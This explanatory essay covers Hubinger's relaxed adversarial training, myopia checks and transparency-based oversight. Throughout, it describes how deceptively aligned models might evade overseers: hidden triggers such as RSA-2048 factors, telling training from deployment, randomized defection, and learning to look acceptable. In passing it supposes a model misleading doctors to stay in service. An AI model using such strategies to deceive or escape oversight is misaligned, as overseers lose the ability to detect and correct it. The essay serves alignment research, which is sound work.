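# Relaxed adversarial training and transparency tools in Evan Hubinger's alignment proposals

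## How relaxed adversarial training is meant to work

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed method for training an AI system to avoid catastrophic behavior even in situations that nobody can reproduce during training. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in his 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of his research at OpenAI and builds on an idea of his mentor there, Paul Christiano. The post is theoretical. It works through formulas, hard cases and conditions for success, but Hubinger did not train a model for it. Many of the eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI that he compared in 2020 rely on the method.

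### The rare input

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as a question, and returns an output, such as an answer or an action. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. During deployment, people use the model on inputs that its developers did not choose.

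Hubinger is concerned that a model can do very well in training and still act catastrophically on some input. Following Christiano, he calls such behavior "unacceptable". Christiano wants acceptability to meet two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average should be good enough for us, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting. For example, it would be acceptable for a medical model to misread a scan, but not to mislead doctors in order to stay in service.

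Hubinger expects any safe system to do something like adding acceptability to the loss, but he thinks this isn't enough by itself. Low loss gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds once the inputs in deployment differ from those in training. Also, a model that plans and searches for good actions may not search for what the loss rewards.

A training objective is outer aligned if we would want a model to pursue it, and a trained model is inner aligned if it actually pursues that objective. Suppose developers reward an assistant for answers that customers rate highly. If flattery earns high ratings, the objective is bad and outer alignment has failed. If the ratings reflect how helpful the answers are, but the model has learned some other goal that happened to produce high ratings in training, inner alignment has failed. In new situations, the model may then keep its skills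 but not its good behavior, and competently pursue the wrong goal.

The hardest version is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. A model could learn from its inputs what the training process rewards and start doing it before gradient descent has replaced its own goal. Its good behavior in training would then no longer be evidence that its goal is good.

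### Why an adversary can fail

The natural response is adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly and trains the model on them. A second system, the adversary, usually does the searching. If a capable adversary finds no such inputs, one hopes that none remain.

Christiano's essay *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) gives a counterexample to this hope, which a comment under the blog post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* reproduces. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that RSA Laboratories published as part of a factoring challenge. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains the two factors. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but no known method can find the pair on existing computers. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly therefore cannot write an input that triggers the bad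 behavior. But someone may well publish the factors while the model is in use, and they could then appear in its input.

The example still works seven years later. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the question, listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on December 1, 2026, and gave an 896-bit number as the largest factored in the challenge's family. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that new cryptographic findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had not broken RSA-2048 encryption, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

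This number illustrates a class of conditions that are easier to recognize than to produce, though nobody expects a real model to use this particular one. Hubinger's more ordinary example is the date. A model that has read a lot of web text could behave well until its input shows that the year is 2030. An adversary can type "2030" into a prompt but cannot fill in the news, software versions and prices of a year that has not happened, so a model that checks for those details would keep behaving well.

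One commenter under the mesaoptimization post suggested letting the adversary edit the model. If some circuit inside amounts to "if RSA-2048 is factored, misbehave", a small change would turn it into "misbehave" and expose the rule. The reply was that the model could implement the same rule in an arbitrarily obfuscated form. Checking whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general, and the edit needed to expose the rule might be very large. The first commenter also noted that a harmless model may contain a circuit for predicting what a hostile opponent would do, and the same kind of edit would make that model look harmful.

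### Describing the input instead

Christiano's remedy is to relax the adversary's task, which gives the method its name. The adversary only has to describe a bad input instead of producing one. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, picks out a set of possible inputs. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

Christiano sets two requirements for the descriptions an adversary may use. It must remain easy enough for the model to never behave unacceptably on any of them, and if the model does behave unacceptably on some, the adversary must be able to find one easily. These requirements conflict because a richer language of descriptions helps the adversary but also allows descriptions on which every model would fail, such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone".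 Because that description already specifies the failure, a perfectly safe model would be penalized along with a dangerous one, and the penalty would not help make the model safer.

The drawback of the relaxation is that developers can't run the model on a description of inputs and watch what it does, as they could with a concrete input. Instead, the overseer has to judge what the model would do, and Hubinger relies on amplification for this.

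In the simplest form of amplification, a human splits a question into parts, asks the model M about them, perhaps many times, and combines the answers. The human and M together form a system called Amp(M). The hope is that Amp(M) is more capable than M alone, much as a manager with a competent staff can answer questions that no single employee could. Training M to imitate Amp(M) then improves M, which in turn improves Amp(M), and the process can be repeated. Its ideal limit is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a human can consult other humans, each of whom can consult still others, in an endless tree. Relaxed adversarial training only requires Amp(M) to remain more capable than M, even if the process never reaches this limit.

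The overseer also gets transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a model computes internally. Without them, the overseer could judge M only by M's past behavior, and a deceptive model makes sure that its behavior looks acceptable.

### The penalty, step by step

Hubinger first writes Christiano's version in symbols. Let M be the model, and let α stand for a pseudo-input.

1. The adversary's question goes to Amp(M): on what pseudo-input would M be especially likely to act unacceptably? Call the answer Adv(M).
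2. A second question also goes to Amp(M): is M unacceptable on this pseudo-input? The answer is C(M, α), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. The penalty is that answer for the adversary's choice:

$$L = C(M, \mathrm{Adv}(M))$$

Training adds L to the ordinary loss, so gradient descent pushes M toward versions for which the overseer says no.

Two things about this bothered him. Everything hangs on excluding the unfair descriptions, and he saw no natural way to draw up the rules. A yes/no verdict also gives a far-fetched situation the same weight as one that will come up next week. His revision replaces the verdict with probabilities, which Amp(M) again supplies. A pseudo-input now works as a test that each actual input x either passes or fails, and C(M, x) stands for M behaving unacceptably on x. With α = Adv(M), the penalty becomes

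$$L = P(\alpha \text{ holds in deployment}) \times P(M \text{ is unacceptable, given that } \alpha \text{ holds})$$

Take the description "the input shows that the operators can no longer switch the model off". Say the overseer puts the chance of that at 0.02, and, knowing little about M's inner workings, puts the chance of unacceptable behavior in that case at 0.5. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Training then changes M, the overseer examines it again, and the new evidence brings the second factor down to 0.001. The penalty for this description falls to 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, a five-hundredfold drop. The first factor has not moved, because it concerns the world. (These figures are only an illustration.)

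The total penalty would probably not fall that far, because the adversary can pick a different description. If another description scores 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003, the penalty becomes 0.0003, and further training targets that description.

The revision also handles most unfair descriptions without separate rules to exclude them. An elaborate scenario designed to corrupt any model will have a tiny first factor, so the product will be tiny too. But an overseer that cannot tell what M would do has no grounds for lowering the second factor, so an opaque model continues to be penalized until the overseer can see that it is safe. Hubinger relies heavily on this default, because it means the adversary only has to describe a plausible failure that the overseer cannot rule out, rather than prove that M would fail.

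Asking for such probabilities raises a technical problem, because whether M misbehaves on a given input is a logical fact, fixed by M's parameters, and ordinary probability theory does not say how to be uncertain about logical facts. Hubinger instead asks the overseer to price a contract that pays one dollar if A and B are both true and refunds the purchase price if B is false. The break-even price q equals the expected return, P(A and B) + q × P(not B). Solving for q gives P(A and B) / P(B), the probability of A given B.

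### What a single description can measure

The product is a stand-in for what one really wants to know, the total probability of unacceptable behavior in deployment. How good a stand-in? If the overseer's probabilities are accurate, then for every α

$$P(\text{failure}) \ge P(\alpha \text{ and failure}) = P(\alpha) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

because failures that fit a description are only some of the failures. The best single description therefore gives a lower bound. Suppose a model fails in two unrelated kinds of situation, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.004. Describing the first kind gives 0.01, and the true total is 0.014.

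The bound is exact when the description covers every failure. Hubinger's footnote required the description to hold in exactly the cases where the model fails. A commenter pointed out that this was too strict, because the description may also cover any number of harmless cases. In the extreme case, where the description fits every input, the first factor is 1 and the second is the total risk.

With that correction, the adversary adds nothing if it may say "any input at all" and the overseer's probabilities are accurate, because one could just ask the overseer how likely M is to fail. Hubinger considers this option and gives two reasons for keeping the adversary. Developers can choose which descriptions to allow, which lets them steer the search toward claims that the overseer can check, and a separate adversary can train on its own reward for finding descriptions with a high penalty. The two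 roles are separate because real overseers are inaccurate. A person with a model's help may overlook the factors of RSA-2048 when asked about all inputs at once, and the adversary's job is to bring them up.

Like the adversary, the overseer cannot sample inputs that contain these factors, so it may not be able to answer questions about them. Hubinger offers a partial argument that it can. A condition that M doesn't know about and can't test for should not change how M behaves, so only the conditions that M can recognize matter. And since Amp(M) contains M, it should know about every condition that M knows about. The second step looks like the weaker one, because M may not report everything its parameters encode when a human asks, especially if M is deceptive. This is why the proposal relies so heavily on transparency tools.

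The overseer is built from the model it inspects, so if M is unacceptable, Amp(M) may be too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He answers that the scheme has to work only for the models that training actually passes through, not for every possible M. Developers could have an older copy that they still trust judge the current model. If it found a fault, it would search back through the saved copies for the point where the fault arose, and training would resume from just before that point, with a correction. This works only if no model can go from honest to capable of fooling its overseer between two inspections.

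### Random failures and the limits of a clean record

A model might misbehave at random on rare occasions, without any trigger. For this case, Hubinger derives an estimate that doesn't use an adversary.

Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step, with every step independent and p the same in training and deployment. Start with no opinion about p, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n training steps without a failure, Bayes' rule gives p the density (n + 1)pⁿ, which piles up close to 1. The probability that m deployment steps all go well is then

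$$\int_0^1 p^m \, (n+1)\, p^n \, dp = \frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

and the probability of at least one failure is what remains:

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With a million clean training steps and 10,000 steps of deployment, this comes to about 1%. With a million of each it is about 50%, and with a hundred million steps of deployment it is 99%. A clean training record is therefore reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than training. That condition is hard for a commercial product to meet, and Hubinger notes that continuing to train after release doesn't help, because a step counts as deployment if a failure there would be irrecoverable. The uniform starting point is deliberately pessimistic, though, and the risk is much lower if one failure is survivable. If it takes d failures to cause a catastrophe, Hubinger's simulations put the risk at roughly the d-th power of the original, so 1% becomes about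 0.01% when it takes two.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that misbehaves at random on purpose. Suppose it cooperates at each step with probability c, and succeeds if it cooperates through all n training steps and then defects at least once in the m deployment steps. Its chance of success is cⁿ(1 − cᵐ), which is greatest when cᵐ = n/(m + n). Once deployed, such a model defects at least once with probability m/(m + n), almost the same as before. Malice by itself therefore adds almost no risk here, as long as the model can't distinguish training steps from deployment steps.

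The derivation depends on that last condition, because it treats training and deployment steps as draws from the same distribution. If a model can tell them apart, p has one value in training and another in deployment, and a million clean training steps are evidence only about the first. The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 would pass a billion training steps and so satisfy the formula. Ruling this out would require removing every detectable difference between training and deployment, while a deceptive model is looking for such differences.

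### A trigger that might not have existed

The factors of RSA-2048 are known to exist, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. Hubinger also wanted a harder case, where nobody could say whether any input would satisfy the trigger, and he chose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function was unresolved in 2019 and might have been false, so an adversary that had to show that a triggering input exists could not have done so. A commenter on the mesaoptimization post gives a similar case, an input whose SHA-512 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) is all zeroes. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such an input exists but have no proof.

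The probability version of the penalty can be applied without a demonstration. In 2019, an overseer could have estimated, say, a 5% chance that a proof would appear while M was in use, multiplied that by the chance that M would misbehave on seeing one, and penalized M accordingly.

Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge had produced it with the assistance of Anthropic's AI system Claude (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib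 communities, 2026).

An input that no adversary could have produced in 2019, or even shown to be possible, existed seven years later. A model trained in 2019 with this trigger, and still in use, would have passed every test that relied on constructing the input, then encountered it in deployment. An adversary's failure to construct an input is therefore poor evidence that a model will never encounter it, and AI progress can make such inputs appear sooner. But this is a single famous problem, so it doesn't show how often such triggers come true or whether training ever produces models that have them.

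The proof's length also makes it a less practical trigger than it seemed in 2019, because seventeen million lines are far more than a model would normally read in one prompt. A model with access to a proof checker could verify the proof, but a model that relied on news of it would be easy to catch, because an adversary can forge a news story. The two prime factors of a large number are a more practical trigger, because they fit in a few lines and the model can detect a forgery by multiplying them. The adversary can only describe an input containing such a trigger, so the overseer has to inspect the model to find out how it would respond.

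## Acceptability predicates and the case for checking myopia

A deceptive model can pass every behavioral test, so an overseer needs to inspect the model itself. In an unfinished research agenda from around 2020, Hubinger argued that the overseer should check for a property that a model would have to lose before it could become deceptive, rather than look for deception directly. He calls such a property an acceptability predicate. His leading candidate was myopia, which means choosing each output by a fixed standard for that output, not by its later consequences.

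### Why not look for deception itself

Suppose an overseer examines a model halfway through training and finds that it is deceptive. The penalty rises, and gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever way most improves the overseer's verdict. That could mean making the model honest or making it better at hiding its deception. If the model is already trying to hide and doing it badly, better hiding may well be the smaller change.

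Passing the check also gives little assurance, because the check covers only the current model. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that behaves well only because of some gap in its reasoning or knowledge, and would become deceptive with more time to think. A tool that catches clumsy deception early in training may also miss competent deception later.

Hubinger also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behavior is deceptive. This seems to be the weakest of his reasons, since an overseer only has to check the models its own training run produces.

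He concluded that anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost. One commenter found this too pessimistic and thought an overseer trained specifically to detect deception could become very good at it, unless the model were much smarter than the overseer. But the commenter agreed that watching the model throughout training would probably make the guarantee much stronger.

### What makes a predicate good

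Many properties could meet Christiano's two conditions, that a model with acceptable behavior and good average performance is good enough, and that requiring acceptability adds little difficulty. Hubinger's post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) also requires that an amplified overseer can verify the property fairly easily and that training can fairly easily find a model that has it.

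These additions favor properties of how a model works inside, because verifying a property of its behavior would mean trying every input, and nobody can write down an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano's own candidate was a form of corrigibility, in which the model respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how a model could learn short-term preferences separately from long-term ones, and why acting on them would be safe. Hubinger liked this form of corrigibility but could not say what an overseer would look for inside the model, and myopia looked easier to specify.

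The agenda of about 2020 sets out the requirements more exactly, with three yes-or-no statements about a model M:

- S(M): M is not catastrophic. In the main case, this means that M is not deceptive.
- A(M): M really has the property that the overseer is checking for, such as myopia.
- O(M): the overseer thinks that M has that property.

S is a weak kind of safety, and Hubinger leaves it to the ordinary loss to make the model helpful. Two conditions connect the statements, and both must hold for every M:

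$$A(M) \rightarrow S(M)$$

$$S(M) \wedge O(M) \rightarrow A(M)$$

If the acceptability predicate A is myopia, the basic acceptability condition is that no myopic model is deceptive. The basic oversight condition is that the overseer's approval is correct whenever the model is not catastrophic. This second condition does not cover catastrophic models, so a deceptive model could fool the overseer without violating it.

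Three yes-or-no statements allow eight combinations. The two conditions exclude three of them and leave five kinds of model:

| Kind of model | S: not catastrophic | A: has the property | O: overseer approves | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | yes | yes | yes | usable |
| Overseer-disallowed | yes | yes | no | buffer |
| Acceptability-disallowed | yes | no | no | buffer |
| Detectably catastrophic | no | no | no | danger |
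| Undetectably catastrophic | no | no | yes | danger |

Hubinger wants to catch a failing model in the buffer zone, where it may have begun to optimize for later consequences but is not yet deceiving anyone. The overseer can see the change at that point.

### Staying out of the danger zone

The remaining safety conditions concern the path training takes through these zones. The buffer condition requires that no single training step can take a model from the effective zone to the danger zone. The oversight gradient condition requires that, inside the buffer zone, gradient descent always moves the model away from danger. Safe initialization requires that training does not start in the danger zone. Hubinger lists this requirement separately from his six conditions because it doesn't depend on which property the overseer checks.

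Together these give a proof by induction. The model starts outside the danger zone, cannot jump into it from the effective zone, and cannot drift into it from the buffer. It therefore never becomes catastrophic, even though the overseer might be helpless against a catastrophic model.

Each condition excludes a particular failure. The buffer condition excludes the worst one, in which a myopic model becomes undetectably deceptive in a single step, so the overseer approves it both before and after.

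The same condition also breaks if the overseer notices that the model is deceptive, but the model learns to hide its deception as training continues. The overseer then stops detecting deception, which is hard to distinguish from training having fixed the problem, so Hubinger counts detectable deception as part of the danger zone. A more competent model could skip the detectable stage, so the overseer can't rely on it as a warning early in training.

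A model can also pass through the buffer, where the overseer correctly objects, and still become deceptive because the penalty pushes it in the wrong direction. This violates the oversight gradient condition. Finally, if the model is already deceptive when oversight begins, safe initialization has failed and the induction has no base case.

The buffer condition is the hardest to be confident about. If the overseer inspects the model only every hundred training steps, the model must take more than a hundred steps to go from myopic to deceptive. Hubinger notes that very large models seem to need relatively few training steps, and that a small change in parameters could greatly change what the model computes.

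*Deep deceptiveness* gives another reason for doubt. It imagines developers who train an AI against every hint of deceptiveness. As the AI learns more general ways of thinking, it combines them in ways that deceive people, because deception would serve its objectives, though none of them looks deceptive by itself. This is a strong objection to a predicate that amounts to a list of suspicious thoughts. It is a weaker objection to checking for myopia, because deception would not serve a truly myopic model's objective. But a myopia check could fail in the same way if harmless-looking parts can suddenly combine into a long-term goal.

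Hubinger's last two conditions concern cost. Performance competitiveness requires the best effective model to be not much worse than the best non-catastrophic one. This pulls against the buffer condition, since a wide buffer excludes many models that are in fact safe. A predicate that specified exactly how the model must work would exclude nearly everything, and developers could then train only what they already knew how to specify. Training competitiveness requires that the check not make training much harder. Here the check takes the form of an extra loss term

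$$L = -P(A(M))$$

where P is the overseer's probability that the model has the property. The adversary's descriptions of bad situations do not appear in this version, because the overseer judges a property of the model as a whole.

### How myopia would remove the motive

The agenda proposes a specific form of myopia. Given an input, the model predicts what HCH, the endless tree of humans consulting humans, would answer, and gives that answer. It aims only to match HCH's answer as closely as possible.

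Such a model can still think about the future. If someone asks it for a ten-year plan for a hospital, it has to reason about those ten years, because HCH would. But it chooses the plan because HCH would give it, not for the plan's effects. A model whose objective covers only its current answer would gain nothing from cooperating now to pursue another goal later.

Defining a myopic agent as one that "only cares about the present" is too loose. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger (2021) imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, since refraining gives up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive model does. But suppose the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, the predecessor probably pressed too, and its score is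 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the predecessor probably did as well, and its score is 0. Even an agent with no interest in the next episode would therefore expect to score 9 points more by refraining.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing gains it 1 point and loses it 10p points in expectation, so it should refrain whenever p is above 10%. By similar reasoning, a model that can't tell training from deployment might find deception worthwhile.

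*Open Problems with Myopia* also points out that for any sequence of actions, some myopic goal would produce it. For example, a model could myopically aim to do well in training, though Xu and Hubinger consider that unlikely. Myopia alone therefore does not satisfy the basic acceptability condition, and the overseer also has to check what standard the model applies to its answers.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* attempts a repair by modifying a standard theory of rational choice so that an agent decides as if its action could not influence any other agent. This blocks the reasoning about predecessors. The commenter Joe Collman doubted that such an agent could be useful, because HCH is made of people, and an agent that reasons badly about other agents would simulate HCH badly. Hubinger also found the theory less natural than he wanted, since the model would need a built-in concept of an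 "agent".

### Whether myopia has "the wrong shape"

In a comment on the 2019 corrigibility post, alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that myopia has "the wrong shape". Turner argued that a model has reason to deceive because it can gain power and defect later, so the overseer should check for that directly. The overseer could verify that the model penalizes itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Turner expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. David Krueger replied that setting the balance between the penalty and the objective might be difficult.

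Abram Demski also felt that the shape was wrong, but he had a different worry. A system with a one-second horizon would still use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half second, so it was unclear how short the horizon would have to be.

Hubinger answered Turner that the effect of myopia on performance depends on the training scheme. Myopia would be a large handicap for a model that learns human values and acts on them, but he argued that it improves performance under amplification, where M learns to predict the answers of a human who consults M. If M optimizes for making its future predictions easier, it can return a blank whenever the human consults it. The human then has to answer alone, which is easier for M to predict than an answer given with M's help. M's predictions improve, but the combined system gets worse. A myopic M optimizes only for matching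 the current answer, so the system can keep improving toward HCH.

This is a good reply on cost, but only for schemes like amplification, and only some of the eleven proposals permit a myopia check. It does not directly address Demski's worry. The proposed form of myopia partly addresses it, because the model has a standard for its answer but no goal for the world over any time horizon, even the next half second.

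The model might still seize computers to predict HCH better. Hubinger addressed this concern in the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), a plan for aligning AI within current machine learning. He answered that the objective must score only what the model outputs across a fixed boundary between itself and the world. He cited a proof by Turner that the general incentive to gain power disappears when an objective concerns actions and observations instead of states of the world. He said this isn't quite enough without further safeguards, including one against the reasoning about predecessors.

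The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the plan more broadly. He argued that if an AI designs a complex machine that has to work for days, something in the system has planned for those days, and he didn't think calling the parts myopic made the system safe. Hubinger agreed that the model must do long-term reasoning but denied that it needs long-term goals. Another commenter, dxu, argued that a faithful imitation of a deceptive process would also deceive. Hubinger agreed and said that the model should imitate a process that doesn't deceive.

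Much depends on whether HCH is safe and capable enough. Hubinger thought it was safe but probably too weak for the most demanding tasks, which would need a more powerful myopic objective. Richard Ngo asked why training would produce a model that wants to imitate HCH rather than one that adopts HCH's long-term goals, since the model has to plan ahead anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce the wrong goal. His plan relies on tools that can recognize a myopic model by examining its internals, and he guessed that building these tools would be the hardest part.

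### Learning to look acceptable

The main objection to the scheme is that it trains the model on the same test used to evaluate it. If a training procedure would produce a misaligned AI, adding the overseer's verdict on myopia to the loss might produce a myopic model instead. It might also produce a misaligned model that looks myopic, which would be harder to detect than the model developers would have had without the check.

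Hubinger called this one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing inside the model is trying to trick the overseer, so the problem is ordinary overfitting. Gradient descent may exploit errors in the overseer's judgment, much as a model can memorize quirks of its training data. He thought this problem was solvable, especially if the property is easy to verify.

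The reply depends on the buffer condition. "Before the model becomes deceptive" covers all of training only if the overseer always gets to act first. If one training step can turn a myopic model into a deceptive one, the model works against the check from that step on, and remedies for overfitting no longer address the problem.

Even ordinary overfitting could remove the buffer. Overfitting to the overseer's judgment would tend to produce a model that is no longer myopic and not yet deceptive, but still looks myopic to the overseer. The basic oversight condition rules out such a model. The penalty would not push the model back, because the overseer approves of it, and training could then make it deceptive with the overseer approving at every step. So the overseer has to remain accurate on models that gradient descent has selected for passing its check. Experiments on training against detectors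 can test whether this is realistic.

### Where oversight can begin

The induction also needs a starting point. The researcher Peter Barnett argued that oversight cannot begin at the start of training, when a model's parameters are random. The overseer would find no features or algorithms to interpret, and adversarial inputs would only produce strings of random tokens. The model would also be useless as an assistant, since it could not write a coherent sentence or recognize what people find acceptable. Barnett concluded that developers must first pretrain the model, for instance on a large amount of text, and make sure that pretraining does not itself produce misalignment.

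For the induction, "initialization" then means the moment when oversight starts, by when the model is no longer random. Hubinger thought a random network would pretty likely be safe, because a deceptive model needs to understand its training process. That argument is much weaker for a model trained on a large part of the web, including descriptions of how developers train models. Hubinger named fine-tuning a pretrained language model as a case where safe initialization could fail.

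Hubinger's 2021 plan calls for guiding "very early training", before the model is capable of deception. Combined with Barnett's point, this means oversight must begin when the model is organized enough for the overseer to read but not yet able to deceive. If models learn to deceive before anyone can interpret them, there is no such period. People or an older, trusted model could do the early oversight, but that would solve only half of Barnett's problem, because no overseer can read a random network.

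### What Hubinger changed his mind about

Hubinger stopped work on the agenda, and others later posted the unfinished document with a list of points on which he had changed his mind. He now thought that understanding myopia carefully was less important than improving transparency tools. He also no longer thought charting paths through the space of models was necessarily a good way to think about what training tends to produce. The buffer and oversight gradient conditions both describe such paths, so this change affects the core of the safety argument. He had come to prefer "training stories", which describe the kind of model developers want and explain why their training process should produce it.

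Myopia also came to seem less urgent because Hubinger thought that large language models already had the right kind. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) accordingly treat these models as predictors of the world. They examine how people could get useful work from the models by carefully choosing what the predictions are conditional on, and they warn of potentially fatal problems with this approach. The description of language models as myopic fits best when they are trained mainly to predict text. Developers now also reward models for the final results of long tasks. This gives a model's early outputs value for what they lead to, so an overseer could not simply assume that the model is still myopic.

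## What the eleven proposals ask of oversight and transparency tools

A myopia check suits some ways of training a model much better than others. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven of them on four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness, and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

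Five of the proposals use amplification. Two use imitative amplification, in which M learns to imitate Amp(M), but with different kinds of oversight. A third uses approval-based amplification, in which M learns to give answers that Amp(M) approves of. The remaining two add reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. One rewards M when the human it advises does well at some task. The other trains a separate agent on the task while M learns to explain that agent to the human. Developers then discard the agent and deploy M.

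In reward modeling, one model learns from human feedback what people would reward, and an agent pursues those rewards. The narrow version stays within one domain. In the recursive version, each agent helps the human give feedback to the next. In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Another proposal trains agents in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, much as evolution may have made humans cooperative. Microscope AI only makes predictions, and people study its internals to see what it has learned about the world. STEM AI works on science, engineering and mathematics and should never model people.

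| Proposal | What the check looks for | Who checks | When | Myopia check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | deception or other catastrophic behavior | humans | after training | doubtful |
| Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | the same | a human with an earlier M | at intervals during training | per step |
| Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | the same | Amp(M) | throughout training | per step |
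| Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | the same | Amp(M) | throughout training | per step |
| Microscope AI | any optimization at all | humans | during training | unnecessary if there is no optimization |
| STEM AI | thoughts outside its subjects | humans | during training | possible, horizon unspecified |
| Narrow reward modeling + transparency tools | deception or other catastrophic behavior, in the agent and the reward model | a human without the model's help | during training | per step or per episode, depending on the reward |
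| Recursive reward modeling + relaxed adversarial training | the same | Amp(M) | throughout training | perhaps per episode |
| Debate with transparency tools | deception or other catastrophic behavior | the opposing debater | during training | per episode, but difficult |
| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective + relaxed adversarial training | the same | Amp(M) | throughout training | doubtful |
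| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning + relaxed adversarial training | the same, in M and the separate agent | Amp(M) | throughout training | per step for M, doubtful for the agent |

A model that is myopic per step chooses each output without regard to later ones, while one that is myopic per episode may plan within one task or debate but not beyond it. Per-episode myopia is harder to verify because the overseer has to establish how far ahead the model plans, not just whether it plans.

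Five of the eleven proposals name relaxed adversarial training. The other six use transparency tools in another way, so all eleven need such tools.

Others have counted differently. *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* (Barnett, 2022) describes all but two of the eleven as a method for outer alignment with some oversight "strapped on". Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, describes seven as pairing a recursive method, such as amplification or debate, with a technique for making the model robust. These two counts are compatible, because adding the reinforcement learning proposal and narrow reward modeling to the newsletter's seven gives nine, which leaves out microscope AI and STEM AI. Two of the newsletter's seven don't use relaxed adversarial training, because one inspects the model only at intervals and the other, debate, has the debaters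 inspect each other.

Most of the proposals rely on transparency tools because most of their methods address outer alignment. These methods specify what to imitate or reward, so something else has to handle inner alignment, and in nearly every case Hubinger proposes looking inside the model. The eleven proposals are therefore much less independent than they appear, and most of them fail together if nobody can build adequate transparency tools. One commenter on the paper thought the convergence on recursive supervision might be a sign of promise, but also worried that the field was giving up the safety of pursuing varied approaches.

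### Inspecting the model or training on the inspection

The simplest approach is to inspect the finished model with transparency tools and, if it has learned a dangerous goal, throw it away and start again. Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah, an interpretability researcher, calls this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. Hubinger thinks this could catch a model that has simply learned the wrong goal, but probably not a deceptive model that is trying to fool the tools.

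Repeated attempts make the errors of the tools more important. Suppose that only one training run in ten produces a safe model, that every safe model passes inspection, and that the tools miss 5% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 safe models and 45 dangerous ones would pass. Nearly a third of the models that pass would be dangerous, even though the tools catch 95% of the dangerous models they see. (The figures are only an illustration.)

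Intermittent oversight means inspecting the model during training. In imitative amplification, M learns to imitate a human who consults a fixed copy of M. Developers periodically replace that copy, and each time, a human inspects the current model with help from an earlier version. This overseer is at least as strong as the system M has been imitating, but M may be stronger than the overseer if it finds a more compact way to do the same work. Hubinger thinks M has to find one for the method to be competitive. Even an overseer stronger than M could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

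The main weakness of periodic inspection is that M can become deceptive between inspections. The overseer then has to catch the deception afterwards, when M may already be hiding it. Relaxed adversarial training instead puts the overseer's judgment into the loss, so that training can push M away from deception before it begins. This creates a risk that M will overfit to the check.

Training on the check requires far more judgments from the overseer than intermittent oversight does. But under intermittent oversight, no training pressure makes M easier to inspect, so it might never pass. Which approach takes more work depends on whether training on the check makes models more or less transparent, which is an empirical question.

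A commenter on the paper described how intermittent oversight could fail even with frequent inspections. M realizes that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human then asks the previous version of M to help examine the new one. While doing so, the previous version realizes the same thing about its own goals and also decides to hide it. Hubinger replied that the previous version was already misaligned, because it behaved well only until it thought the matter through. The overseer would have to catch that earlier misalignment, which he agreed could be quite difficult. He again suggested verifying myopia instead.

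### How the training method affects the check

The overseer's quality also depends on how developers train M. Approval-based amplification rewards M for convincing a human, so M might learn to hide facts from that human during oversight, but it might also become a more informative assistant, which would improve oversight. If developers instead reward M for the human's success at a task, M has to present what it knows in a form that people can use, which could make it more transparent. But it also learns to influence what people do, which could teach it to trick them.

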